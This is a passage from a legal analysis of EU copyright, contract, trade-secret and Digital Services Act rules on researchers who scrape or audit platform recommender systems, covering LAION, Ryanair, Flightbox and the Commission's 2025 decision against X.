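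This applies the reasoning of *Ryanair* to a later directive, and a court need not accept it. The European Parliament and Council wanted to remove legal uncertainty for researchers whose licences exclude mining, and it would be strange if they had protected copying whole films but not counting views. Until a court decides, a team that downloads videos may have a better defence against a contract claim than one that records only numbers, although data protection law encourages researchers to collect less data.

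Szkalej points out that the exception also excludes computer programs, so it doesn't cover mining an app's code. Article 3(3) lets companies take measures to protect the security and integrity of their systems, if those measures go no further than necessary. Szkalej thinks that CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software) and limits on request rates could qualify. The Hamburg guidance treated it as unlawful to bypass a CAPTCHA or even to ignore robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The guidance predates the current German rules, and robots.txt blocks nothing by itself, but a team that bypasses a technical barrier puts its claim to lawful access at risk.

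Finally, Article 7(1) makes the clause unenforceable but sets no fine for companies that include it. Szkalej expects cautious researchers to obey such clauses anyway, since few of them are copyright lawyers.

### What national courts have decided since 2024

The most useful recent ruling for researchers comes from Hamburg. LAION, a German non-profit association, built a public dataset that links to images on the web and describes them. To check whether descriptions matched pictures, it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website, whose terms banned bots and scraping. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement and lost in September 2024. The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, confirmed the result in December 2025 (*KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

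The appeal court held that building the dataset was itself scientific research, because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. It didn't matter that commercial companies could also use the dataset, since none of them had decisive influence over LAION. The lower court had reasoned similarly. Its headnotes, as translated in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), state that creating a free public dataset is non-commercial whatever others later do with it. A non-profit audit group whose main work is research could make the same argument, even without a university's backing.

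Under copyright law, the website's ban had no effect on mining for research. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court took the view that rightholders can't reserve their rights against such mining. But Kneschke was a photographer suing over copyright rather than a platform suing for breach of contract, so the court did not have to decide whether LAION had agreed to the agency's terms, or what would follow if it had. The ruling isn't final either. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

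Journalists and others who don't qualify as research organisations have to rely on Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. It allows anyone to mine lawfully accessible material for any purpose, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, such as in machine-readable form for online content. Article 7(1) doesn't protect this exception from contracts. In the Hamburg case, the appeal court found that the agency's ban, written in ordinary prose rather than code, was not machine-readable by 2021 standards.

 

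The Danish court took the opposite view of a similar clause. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)* explains that BoligPortal's policy, linked at the foot of its front page, banned scraping and mining in plain text. The court considered the ban machine-readable because the text was part of the site's HTML code, and it granted a preliminary injunction against ReData. Recital 18 of the directive supports this reading, since it lists a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means. The Hamburg reasoning may also date quickly, because it relied partly on software in 2021 being unable to interpret such a clause, which current language models can do. A journalist should assume that a plainly worded ban on mining counts as a reservation.

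### Control of unfair standard terms

Whether a ban is enforceable can depend on who the researcher is, as well as on what they copy or study. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13), a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade, business or profession.

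Whether a person counts as a consumer depends on the purpose of the contract, not on how knowledgeable the person is. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* reports a ruling that applied the directive even to investors in a closed-end fund, if they had invested for non-professional purposes. An academic who opens test accounts for a funded project is acting professionally, and so is very unlikely to be a consumer. A teenager or parent who donates data from a private account almost certainly is one.

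Researchers who use their old private accounts for a study fall between consumers and professionals. In *Schrems v Facebook Ireland* (2018), a case about where a consumer could sue, the CJEU held that a user keeps consumer status only if the use has not become predominantly professional. When deciding which country's law applies, however, consumer protection depends on the situation when the contract was formed, according to a ruling reported in NOVA Consumer Lab's December 2025 review. That case concerned later financial transactions, not a change from private to professional use, so researchers can rely on it only by analogy.

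A scraping ban might be enforceable even against a consumer. The company can argue that the ban protects other users' privacy and its own servers, and that ordinary users lose little from it.

German law goes further than the directive by also letting courts review standard terms in contracts between businesses and in those with public bodies such as state universities. Section 307 of the Civil Code invalidates a term that unreasonably disadvantages the other party, for instance by departing from a basic principle of the law it displaces. Golla and v. Schönfeld applied this test to Facebook's ban on automated access and argued that the ban was void because the mining exception expresses such a principle. They acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether copyright exceptions can serve as a benchmark.

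The two scholars were less convinced by an argument from academic freedom alone. Facebook has property interests and its users have an interest in data protection, so they did not think a ban on automated access without the company's permission was inherently unreasonable. German courts take constitutional rights into account when they review platforms' terms. Schwemmer and Vogel (2023), in *ZR-Examensklausur*, discuss cases in which the Federal Court of Justice did so when platforms had blocked users' accounts. Those users wanted to speak on the platform, so a researcher who wants to copy what others said there would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning.

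### Which court and which law

A researcher may be unable to rely on German law, because platforms' terms often specify another law and sometimes another court. X's European terms, for example, specify Irish law. When the parties are professionals in different EU countries, courts generally respect such a choice, and it probably displaces section 307.

Irish courts have enforced jurisdiction clauses in website terms several times. A&L Goodbody's *High Court confirms enforceability of jurisdiction clause agreed electronically by "click-wrapping"* (2019) describes a case in which a Romanian company had accepted such a clause by clicking. In a later case, Flightbox, a Polish company that extracted Ryanair's fares for travel agents' sites, had already gone to court in Poland, arguing that Ryanair was abusing a dominant position. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Screen-scraping* reports that the Irish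 High Court still took the case in 2023. The judge reasoned that nobody could get the data without agreeing to Ryanair's terms, which gave the Irish courts exclusive jurisdiction, so the Polish court had to wait.

Flightbox did not formally appear in Dublin, and the judge granted an injunction without a contested hearing. According to Decisis' *Airline granted judgment in default of appearance in proceedings concerning screen scraping*, the court found that the terms bound Flightbox and that its scraping breached them. Since nobody argued the other side, the ruling is weak authority on whether a scraping ban is valid, but it shows that a defendant who ignores a claim can face an injunction. A university with a good defence under Article 3 still has to present it, possibly in a foreign court. A company must normally sue consumers where they live, which makes it easier for them to defend a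 claim.

If the terms of use choose Irish law, the mining exception still applies, because every EU country has to provide one that contracts cannot override. It might not apply if they choose Californian or Texan law, and Szkalej warns that a court could then have to enforce a contractual ban on mining even though the researcher has infringed no copyright.

The EU's Rome I Regulation limits the risk that a company will avoid EU rules by choosing foreign law in its contract. Under Article 3(4), a choice of non-EU law can't override mandatory EU rules if all other relevant elements of the situation are in the EU. If the contracting company is American, that condition isn't met, because one important element is outside the EU. Recital 81 of the Copyright Directive confirms that Article 3(4) protects the directive's rules on authors' contracts but doesn't mention text and data mining. A company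 could cite that omission, although Article 3(4) is worded generally and needs no such confirmation. The risk is lower with large platforms that contract with Europeans through an Irish subsidiary than with smaller services, including some AI companies, that have no European entity.

### Logged-out scraping in the weight-loss study

Suppose a doctoral student who has never had an account on the video platform runs the hashtag scraper for the university team, recording videos and view counts without bypassing any technical barrier.

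Under German law, the terms of an openly accessible website probably don't form a contract. Golla and v. Schönfeld, citing rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, regard them as one-sided conditions that don't bind a visitor. The *Billigfluege* ruling suggests that an Irish court might disagree. Without a contract, the company can still sue over copyright or the database right, but Article 3 of the Copyright Directive should be a defence to both claims.

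If there is a contract, the Database Directive offers an uncertain defence. The team would have to show that the platform holds a database right, that the student is a lawful user, and that the videos are an insubstantial part of the whole. The hashtags probably cover a tiny share of the platform's content, but the Danish court's approach to small extracts makes it debatable whether that share is insubstantial. The Software Directive doesn't help, because the team is collecting what the platform displays rather than studying a program it has a copy of.

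The mining exception is much stronger. The university is a research organisation, the videos are freely available online, and copyright protects most of them. A court in any EU country should therefore refuse to enforce the ban against downloading and analysing them. The exception may not cover the view counts, since they are facts and the company may have no exclusive right in them. The team can argue that collecting them is part of analysing the videos, and a court would probably be reluctant to separate the two.

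Rules on unfair contract terms add little protection, because the student is working professionally and so isn't a consumer, and section 307 of the German Civil Code applies only if German law governs the contract. If the terms choose Irish law and Irish courts, the team may have to defend itself in Dublin, where it could still rely on Ireland's version of the text and data mining exception.

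## Judging what trade-secret law lets a researcher learn

A researcher who has never accepted a platform's terms can still face a trade-secret claim, because trade-secret law also binds people who have no contract with the company. In the EU, the main text is *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2018. It protects companies less than a patent would, because under recital 16 it creates no exclusive right to the information. Anyone may discover the same thing independently, and a company can object only to how somebody obtained, used or disclosed it.

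According to Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, member states may give companies stronger protection than the directive requires but may not weaken its protection of competing interests. They may not cut back Article 3, which lists lawful ways to acquire a secret, or Article 5, which lists exceptions. A researcher in any EU country should therefore be able to rely on both articles through the national statute.

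### Which parts of a recommender can be secret

Under Article 2, information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A recommendation system contains several kinds of information, and some meet these conditions better than others.

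A company can most easily claim trade-secret protection for source code that stays on its servers. Outsiders can't read the code, rivals would like to, and the company presumably limits which employees can open it. But Mylly (2021) argues in *Preserving the Public Domain* that a program's commercial value must come from the parts that are actually secret, so perhaps only small parts of the code qualify. Code that a company has published, as Reddit did with most of its ranking code, is no longer secret.

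Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to score each video. A single weight means nothing alone, but Article 2 also protects information "as a body", so a company can claim the whole set. *Trade Secrets Litigation Trends in the EU* (2023), a study by the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), describes a 2018 Milan ruling that supports this. The court assessed a dataset as a whole and found that its value lay in how dynamic technologies could process it. Weights that a company keeps to itself probably qualify as trade secrets, and a researcher who only watches feeds can't realistically recover them.

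Ranking signals are harder to classify. These are the inputs that affect the order of videos, such as watch time, and the weight the system gives each one. Published audits of TikTok show that watch time matters, but the exact weight a platform gives it is probably known only inside the company. Whether findings between these extremes can be trade secrets depends largely on what "readily accessible" means. EUIPO reports that in 2021 Austria's Supreme Court considered how much time or money an outsider would need to obtain the information independently. Mylly likewise concludes that information visible on simple inspection can't be a trade secret, while information that takes heavy reverse engineering can.

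On that approach, an audit that takes nine person-months, as the repeat of earlier TikTok audits did, may well uncover something that was not readily accessible. The company may therefore have had a secret, which the researchers need a lawful way of acquiring, but this alone doesn't make the audit unlawful.

A company's trade-secret claim is weakest for output that users can see. A video that a platform shows to its users isn't secret, even if each user sees a different selection. A company could still argue that a large collection of feeds is secret as a whole. Aplin, Radauer and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of EU Trade Secrets Law in the Data Economy*, reject a similar argument about data drawn from public sources, on the grounds that if the data aren't secret, combining them doesn't make them so.

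A 2020 Belgian ruling may fit personalised feeds better. EUIPO reports that the court regarded a company's client list as protectable, but held that a former employee had lawfully rebuilt part of it from personal knowledge and public information. By the same reasoning, a platform's internal table of how often it recommends dieting videos to each age group may be a trade secret, but researchers who estimate the same figures from feeds have not taken them from that table.

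#### Embarrassing findings and blanket claims

A company might also argue that an unflattering finding is a trade secret because publishing it would hurt its business. Recital 14 gives this some support, since it treats information as commercially valuable if disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. Aplin and colleagues point out that the recital overlooks a key part of Article 2, which requires the information to be valuable because it is secret. They would ask whether the information gives its holder an advantage over competitors. Revealing that a platform shows dieting videos to girls may damage its reputation, but keeping this secret does not help it build a better recommender. Recital 14 also refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, which a company would struggle to show if the finding concerned harm to minors.

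The requirement of reasonable steps limits blanket claims. A company must specify what it considers secret, though its security doesn't have to be perfect. In a 2020 criminal case described by EUIPO, Estonia's Supreme Court found former employees not liable because their employer had declared all company information confidential without identifying the trade secrets. A line in the terms of use that calls everything about a service a trade secret is open to the same objection. Mylly adds that a contract cannot turn readily accessible information into a trade secret.

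EUIPO found that 18% of unsuccessful trade-secret claims failed at least partly because the information wasn't secret, and another 18% because the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Only 6% failed for lack of commercial value.

### Whether inferring a ranking rule takes a secret

Suppose researchers never see a platform's code but record enough feeds to work out roughly how it ranks videos. It is unclear whether they have acquired the company's secret or produced information of their own.

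Bodo and colleagues lean towards the first view. They argue that if an algorithm is a trade secret, its holder can prohibit unauthorised copying of materials from which others could deduce it. Article 4(2)(a) covers such materials. If feeds are among them, a researcher could unlawfully acquire the secret without seeing any code. The company might not need direct evidence of copying. In a Spanish case from 2019, reported by EUIPO, the courts presumed unlawful acquisition because two complex software products were almost identical.

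On the opposing view, the researchers have created something new. A statistical analysis of sixty feeds estimates, with a margin of error, how the feeds respond to watch time. It does not contain the company's rules and weights, and many different sets of rules and weights could produce similar feeds. If the estimate matched the company's figure, the researchers could argue that this was independent discovery, which Article 3(1)(a) makes lawful. Article 4(2)(a) also helps them because it covers only materials "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder", and a feed on a user's phone has arguably left the company's control.

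Which view is more convincing probably depends on how precise the result is. Most social media audits produce coarse findings, such as that watch time counts for more than likes, and a rival couldn't copy anything from these. But a reconstruction accurate enough to run a competing feed would have much of the secret's commercial value, and it would be odd to say that nobody had acquired the secret.

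Mylly avoids the problem by arguing that someone who takes a program apart does gain access to the trade secret, but lawfully, because the directive permits reverse engineering. On this account, the information can remain the original holder's secret as long as it doesn't become generally known. Researchers can accept that they learned a secret and still have a complete defence if they learned it in a permitted way.

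### When testing becomes unlawful acquisition

Article 3(1)(b) makes it lawful to acquire a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object". The product must be available to the public or lawfully held by someone with no valid legal duty to refrain from learning the secret.

A company could object that its ranking system is a service on a server, not a product or an object. But the app is certainly a product, and the feed that researchers observe is part of it. Article 3(1)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive is also broader than the Software Directive, which protects only a person entitled to use a copy of the program. For products available to the public, Article 3(1)(b) mentions neither a copy nor a licence.

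Even if a court accepted the objection, the company would still have to prove unlawful acquisition under Article 4(2), meaning unauthorised access, appropriation or copying, or other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". Dubey notes that EU law does not itself define honest commercial practices, so national courts must interpret the phrase. The standard is awkward to apply to academics, who are not engaged in commerce, but a careful study in the public interest does not much resemble industrial espionage.

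#### Whether the terms of use can take the right away

Under recital 16, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though the law can limit the freedom to make such agreements. Article 3 is more complicated than the recital, which on its own suggests that any valid ban on reverse engineering removes the article's protection.

Mylly divides Article 3(1)(b) at the word "or", so that the condition about a valid duty applies only to products a company has supplied to a restricted circle. On this reading, a contractual ban makes no difference under trade-secret law if the product is available to the public. Other scholars cited by Mylly also argue that companies can't use contracts to prevent reverse engineering of mass-market products. An app that anyone may download seems a clear example of a publicly available product.

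According to Aplin and colleagues, someone who buys a self-driving car may take it apart to see how it works, but the manufacturer can forbid a customer who only rents it from doing so. This distinction is less helpful to researchers, because people who use a video platform don't buy it but use it under a licence, which is closer to renting.

Mylly's reading follows the grammar of the article more closely, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. A researcher still shouldn't treat the point as settled, because when EUIPO reported in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet clarified the directive's key provisions.

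If a ban does count, a researcher who breaks it loses the protection of Article 3(1)(b), and the company can argue that knowingly breaking a valid promise is contrary to honest commercial practices. A court that agreed would find the acquisition unlawful. Under Article 4(3), any later use or disclosure without the company's consent would then be unlawful too. Article 4(4) extends liability to others who knew, or should have known, that they got the secret from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. A journal or newspaper could therefore be liable for publishing the result even if it had never accepted the platform's terms, which normally bind only the account holder.

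#### Which clauses count

The duty must be "legally valid", so national and EU rules on enforceability also matter here. Aplin and colleagues mention the argument that a ban creates no valid duty if it contradicts the Software Directive's rules on studying a program. Mylly notes that member states are free not to enforce bans on reverse engineering, and reports that the German scholar Ansgar Ohly has questioned whether standard terms can validly impose them. If a German court struck out a ban under section 307 of the Civil Code, the company would have no contractual duty to invoke under Article 3.

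The duty must also limit "the acquisition of the trade secret". A ban on reverse engineering does. A ban on scraping restricts how people collect data, and a ban on false birthdays restricts what they say about themselves. Breaking either of these rules is a breach of contract, but neither is obviously a promise not to learn how the ranking works. The company could still cite both breaches as evidence of dishonest conduct.

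Confidentiality clauses, which researchers sometimes accept in return for research data or a private briefing, are more dangerous. Under Article 4(3)(b), disclosing a secret in breach of such a clause is unlawful even if the person acquired it lawfully. Claims of this type were the most common in the EUIPO study, at 29%. But a researcher who learned a secret through lawful testing, and who owes the company no duty to keep it confidential or limit its use, may publish it.

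### Whether the exceptions cover academics

Bodo and colleagues claimed in 2017, based on Article 5, that the directive exempts journalists but not academics. The text of Article 5 doesn't support so sharp a distinction.

Article 5(a) requires courts to dismiss a claim if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret "for exercising the right to freedom of expression and information". This includes respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media, but the media are only an example of who benefits, and the article doesn't mention journalists. Recital 19 singles out investigative journalism, but with the words "in particular", which don't exclude other uses. The right comes from Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives it to everyone, so an academic who publishes an audit is exercising it just as a reporter is.

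Dubey also describes the exception in terms of the Charter right rather than a profession, but warns that the exception provides no precise test. Courts have to balance the interests in each case. A paper reporting that a platform recommends harmful videos to children would have a strong claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the paper also printed a working copy of the ranking formula and readers didn't need it to understand or check the finding.

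Article 5(b) protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided that they acted to protect the general public interest. This applies to academics too, but it suits a finished investigation better than a study that has just begun, because researchers who test whether a platform treats girls differently don't yet know whether there is any wrongdoing to reveal. However, Recital 20 leaves courts free to protect a defendant who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met these conditions.

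Under Article 5(d), courts must also dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant acted to protect "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law". Academic freedom is an obvious candidate, because Article 13 of the Charter protects it together with scientific research. This exception may be the best answer to the 2017 claim, since it can cover academic research even though the directive doesn't name academics. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give that interest against a company's secret.

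Article 1(2) also states that the directive doesn't affect the exercise of freedom of expression and information. Article 3(2) treats acquisition, use or disclosure as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it, so a statutory right of access to data can be a defence to a trade-secret claim. Under Recital 18, however, a person who lawfully receives a secret in this way may still have a legal duty to keep it confidential.

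The exceptions in Article 5 block only the remedies that the directive itself provides, and recital 39 leaves contract law unaffected. A company that loses its trade-secret claim because the researcher was exercising freedom of expression can therefore still sue for breach of its terms of use. Aplin and colleagues warn that companies can use contracts to restrict information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, and so avoid the checks in Articles 3 and 5. They compare this to the *Ryanair* ruling, in which an owner without database rights was free to restrict its data by contract.

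### What a court can order

A court can temporarily forbid a researcher to use or disclose the alleged secret before it has decided the case. This is the remedy that matters most to a team about to publish. In some commercial disputes, the defendant can instead deposit a guarantee and keep using the information until judgment. Article 10(2) rules this out for disclosure, so a researcher can't deposit a guarantee in order to publish the alleged secret.

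Before granting such an order, the court may require the company to provide evidence that a trade secret exists, that the company holds it, and that somebody has acquired it unlawfully or is about to disclose it. The court must also consider the public interest and fundamental rights where appropriate. The order lapses at the researcher's request unless the company starts full proceedings by the deadline the judge sets or, if the judge sets none, within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer. A researcher who suffers loss from an unjustified order can ask for compensation, though this helps more with legal costs than with a finding about an election that is already over.

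If the company wins the full case, the court can make the ban permanent and order the researcher to destroy files that contain the secret. An audit could lose its dataset this way, which would leave others unable to check the result. The court can also award damages against a person who knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful. In the 60 cases where EUIPO could find the exact sum, the median award was about €33,000, but a few very large awards raised the average to about €411,000. Most of those disputes were commercial, and a company would find it harder to prove lost profits from an academic paper.

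The directive covers only civil law. Some countries also treat certain trade-secret violations as crimes, and 6% of the proceedings in the EUIPO study were criminal. A team should therefore check its own country's criminal law.

### What companies have actually sued over

EUIPO collected 695 proceedings from all 27 member states, representing about 586 separate cases, with judgments published between January 2017 and October 2022. Companies often sued former employees, who made up 38% of defendants. The most common subject was customer lists and similar marketing information. Companies won only 27% of the proceedings in which a court ruled on infringement.

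The study's statistics don't identify any case against an academic for auditing an algorithm, but they can't rule one out, because several countries don't publish many lower-court judgments and the study doesn't cover disputes that ended in arbitration or a settlement. It also stops in October 2022, before the DSA's rules on research access applied. It can therefore show only that such lawsuits were not a visible part of trade-secret litigation in those years.

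In the same figures, reverse engineering was the basis of a successful defence in only about 1% of failed claims. Defendants rarely raised the exceptions in Article 5. Freedom of expression and information succeeded three times and whistleblowing once. Courts have thus had few opportunities to explain how these rules apply to someone who tests a product in the public interest, which leaves researchers with little guidance.

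A company can benefit from a trade-secret claim without suing. Trade secrets, unlike patents, need no official approval, so a company can call its ranking system a trade secret in a letter and leave the recipient to guess whether a court would agree. Aplin and colleagues call a similar practice in contracts "overclaiming" and expect the risk of a lawsuit to make others more cautious, even if the claim would fail. They write about data sharing between businesses, but a doctoral student is likely to be more cautious than a business. Statistics based on court judgments don't count studies that researchers abandon after receiving such a letter.

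The directive addresses abuse, but only once a company has gone to court. Under Article 7(2), a judge can penalise a company that brings a manifestly unfounded claim abusively or in bad faith, and recital 22 mentions claims meant to intimidate or harass. EUIPO counted 36 counterclaims alleging bad faith, only five of which succeeded. Article 7(2) does not cover a threatening letter that never leads to a lawsuit.

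### The test accounts with and without a ban

Suppose the team runs its sixty test accounts and finds that weight-loss videos make up 12% of what the 16-year-old girls' accounts receive and 4% of what the boys' do.

If the platform's terms contain no ban on reverse engineering, the team has a strong position under trade-secret law. The team calculated the two percentages itself from videos that the platform chose to display, so they are probably not the company's secret. If a court disagreed, the team could reply that it had observed and tested a publicly available product.

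The team may publish, because it has signed no confidentiality agreement and a real 16-year-old could see a similar feed and describe it to anyone. The company's best argument would be that it admits only people who give their true age, so the team's invented birthdays made its access unauthorised or at least dishonest. The invented birthdays did break the contract, but they didn't give the team access to anything confidential.

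Now suppose that the terms do ban reverse engineering. If the team only counts videos, the answer probably stays the same, because measuring what a service displays is not an attempt to discover how it works. The risk increases if the team also varies watch time and registered age across the accounts, estimates how much each contributes to the ranking, and plans to publish the estimates. That is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense. To win a trade-secret claim, the company would have to persuade the court of all of the following:

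- the estimates are precise enough to contain a trade secret, and the company took reasonable steps to protect it;
- the ban is valid under the law that governs the contract;
- the ban counts even though the app is available to the public, contrary to Mylly's reading of Article 3;
- breaking the ban was contrary to honest commercial practices;
- none of the exceptions in Article 5 protects the team.

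The team needs to win on only one of these points, so the trade-secret claim would probably fail. A breach-of-contract claim, however, requires only a valid ban that covers what the team did. The team can reduce both risks by publishing how much weight-loss content each group received and leaving out the ranking estimates, which it doesn't need to answer its original question.

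## Collecting public data under the Digital Services Act when the terms forbid it

A platform that loses a trade-secret claim can still sue for breach of contract, and the contract defences described so far come from laws written for other purposes. Article 40(12) of the DSA deals with platform research directly. It requires very large platforms to give certain researchers access, "without undue delay", to data that is publicly accessible in their online interface, including real-time data where technically possible.

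*Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Daphne Keller, notes that the article is 96 words long and doesn't mention scraping. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the article, decided that X had broken it, partly by banning qualified researchers from scraping. X is contesting the decision in court. The text of the decision became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives posted a copy with many figures blacked out.

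### Who qualifies, and for what

Researchers must meet five conditions to use Article 40(12), and the Commission and X agree that all five apply together:

- they are independent from commercial interests;
- they disclose who funds the research;
- they can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data;
- the data they want, and the period they want it for, are necessary and proportionate to the research;
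- they use the data solely for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU.

The listed conditions do not include a university post. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Commission also ruled out refusing people solely because they have no affiliation or are based outside the EU. A campaign group that isn't a "research organisation" under the Copyright Directive may therefore still qualify under the Digital Services Act.

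X and the Commission disagreed most about the word "solely". On X's reading, a researcher who collects posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU, to learn how foreign propaganda networks operate would not qualify, because the data doesn't directly and exclusively concern risks in the EU. The Commission took "solely" to limit what researchers do with the data, so they may collect material from elsewhere if it helps them understand a risk in the EU. It also rejected X's view that research must examine the platform's design rather than what people post there. Marsh and Seiling consider it unclear whether every publication based on the data must also serve this purpose of understanding risks in the EU.

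Even on the broad reading, much research falls outside Article 40(12). Keller gives the example of a linguist who follows a slang term from Urban Dictionary and 4chan to Instagram. The article could cover only the Instagram part, because the other sites aren't very large platforms. Even then, the linguist would have to connect the term to a listed risk such as discrimination. A study of what oil companies say about climate change would probably get no protection. Keller worries that researchers will drop such projects for ones that funders and ethics boards can approve more easily.

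### The clause in X's terms

X's scraping ban was part of a wider clause that forbade anyone to access the service "by any means (automated or otherwise)" except through interfaces that X published or under a separate agreement with X that allowed it. The Commission read the clause as covering even a researcher who copies posts by hand.

X has had to comply with Article 40(12) since 28 August 2023. Until 9 November, it had no effective process for giving researchers the consent its terms required. It then opened an application form for its API, and six days later it added a reference to Article 40 to its Developer Agreement. The new wording concerned material retrieved through the API, and the ordinary terms still banned scraping. In the Commission's view, this left researchers unsure whether they could scrape and made ethics boards and journals unlikely to accept their projects.

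### X's arguments and the Commission's answers

X argued that EU law lets platforms forbid scraping by contract, and cited *Ryanair v PR Aviation*. X said the only open question was when such a ban binds third parties. The Commission's reply on scraping doesn't discuss the case, but *Ryanair* does little to support X's argument. The user rights at issue there exist only where the company holds an exclusive right, whereas Article 40(12) applies to public data on a very large platform whether or not the company owns any right in the data. The Commission held that a contractual ban on independent access directly contradicts Article 40(12).

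X had a better argument about the wording. Article 40(12) requires platforms to "give access", which X understood as controlled access for a specific purpose, not a right to scrape. X pointed out that when EU legislators wanted to permit text and data mining, they wrote an exception with defined conditions. The Commission relied on recital 98, under which platforms "should not prevent" researchers who meet the conditions from using public data. The next sentence of the recital adds that platforms should provide access. The Commission concluded that platforms have two duties, one to supply data and one not to stop researchers from collecting it themselves.

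A recital can't add a duty that the article lacks, so the EU courts will have to decide whether "give access" covers both. The Commission's reading seems more natural. If a company supplies some posts through an API and threatens to sue anyone who records the same posts from the screen, it is hard to say that the company gives access to what is publicly accessible in its interface.

X also invoked its right to property and its freedom to conduct a business. It argued that the Commission wanted to open the platform to every scraper, and that scrapers send "millions or even billions of requests", which strain its servers and slow the service for users. The Commission replied that the exemption would cover only qualified researchers, who are far fewer than the scrapers X complained about, and that X could still use technical checks to detect other scrapers. The Commission didn't estimate how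 much traffic qualified researchers would cause, but a few hundred academic projects are unlikely to strain a platform of X's size.

X probably damaged its case by warning that developers might scrape instead of paying for its API. The Commission answered that X could limit the exemption to qualified researchers, so this argument amounted to using the ban to sell researchers API access.

On privacy, X cited Clearview and MegaFace as companies that had scraped social media on a large scale for commercial purposes. Such companies would fail the condition on commercial independence. X also noted that, under recital 98, platforms should anonymise or pseudonymise personal data where the research allows it, which scraping doesn't do. The Commission replied that this duty concerns data the platform hands over. Researchers who scrape must still protect privacy, because data protection is one of the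 conditions they have to meet and the GDPR applies to them anyway.

X raised trade secrets mainly to defend its strict screening of applications. It cited the Trade Secrets Directive and argued that large volumes of public data can give others a commercial or strategic advantage, and that rivals or hostile governments might pose as researchers. The Commission pointed out that X sold equally detailed data to paying customers, and that rivals and governments could afford the price, which Marsh and Seiling put at $5,000 or more a month. X had mentioned security, privacy or confidentiality in only a small share of its rejections.

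Finally, X argued that the whole system was unenforceable until the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that Article 40(13) requires. The Commission answered that this requirement applies to other parts of Article 40, including access to non-public data, and that Article 40(12) needs no further rules.

### Why X could not insist on being asked first

X maintained that it had never banned scraping outright, since anyone could ask for a separate agreement, and that no researcher had asked. The Commission held that requiring researchers to ask was itself a breach. API access can't begin until the company issues credentials, but researchers can collect data from public pages without its help. Waiting for permission therefore adds time without a practical need, which makes it an "undue delay".

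The Commission also reasoned that X had no need to require permission if it meant to approve everyone who met the five conditions, since it could exempt them in its terms. If X meant to refuse some of them, it was claiming a power that Article 40(12) doesn't give it. Without such an exemption, a qualified researcher who scraped without asking would be liable to X for breach of contract. The Commission noted that X had never advertised the possibility of requesting permission, and took the lack of requests as a sign that the opaque process put researchers off.

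X could reply that the legislators expected somebody to check the five conditions before collection begins. The conditions require researchers to disclose their funding in an "application" and to meet the security requirements of each "request", and a person who scrapes without asking has made neither. But the legislators gave no regulator the task of checking the conditions for public data, and if the platform did it, the company under study would decide who may study it. Under the Commission's approach, the check comes later, when the platform notices the scraper and asks who is running it.

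X's handling of API applications shows what can happen when a platform checks applicants itself. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, according to a figure Marsh and Seiling found unredacted in the published copy. One month's rate isn't enough to tell how many of the rejected applicants deserved access, and X complained that the Commission had never determined this. But X had only three employees checking applications, all part-time, and some applicants waited more than a month for a reply. Marsh and Seiling are not neutral, since Marsh's employer, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had failed to get data from X, but they take these facts from the Commission's file.

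Successful applicants could retrieve 1 million posts a month, compared with 10 million under Twitter's former free academic programme. X replied that other platforms set stricter limits and that one applicant had wanted only 250,000. The Commission objected mainly to the procedure, because researchers who needed more had to make a second request after getting access, and one had waited months for an answer. It accepted X's six-month initial access period as lawful.

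The Commission fined X €120 million in total, of which €40 million was for the breaches of Article 40(12). The rest was for X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission did not set a separate fine for the scraping ban.

### What an API leaves out

Researchers would have less reason to scrape if an API returned everything on the platform. X admitted that its API didn't cover all public data. The gaps included job advertisements and community pages. The Commission added that the API omitted the warnings X places over sensitive posts and its restrictions on sharing some other posts.

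Even a complete API couldn't replace scraping for research on recommendations. To test a recommender, a researcher interacts with it, for example by watching three dieting videos to the end, and records what appears next. An API that returns posts matching a search term would provide the videos but not the recommendations that followed. The Commission called scraping and similar methods indispensable for this reason, and noted that researchers also need them to check whether the API is accurate.

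Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe such a check on two other platforms. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts received, and then requested the same posts from Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API. Instagram's minimum follower count for authors by itself excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

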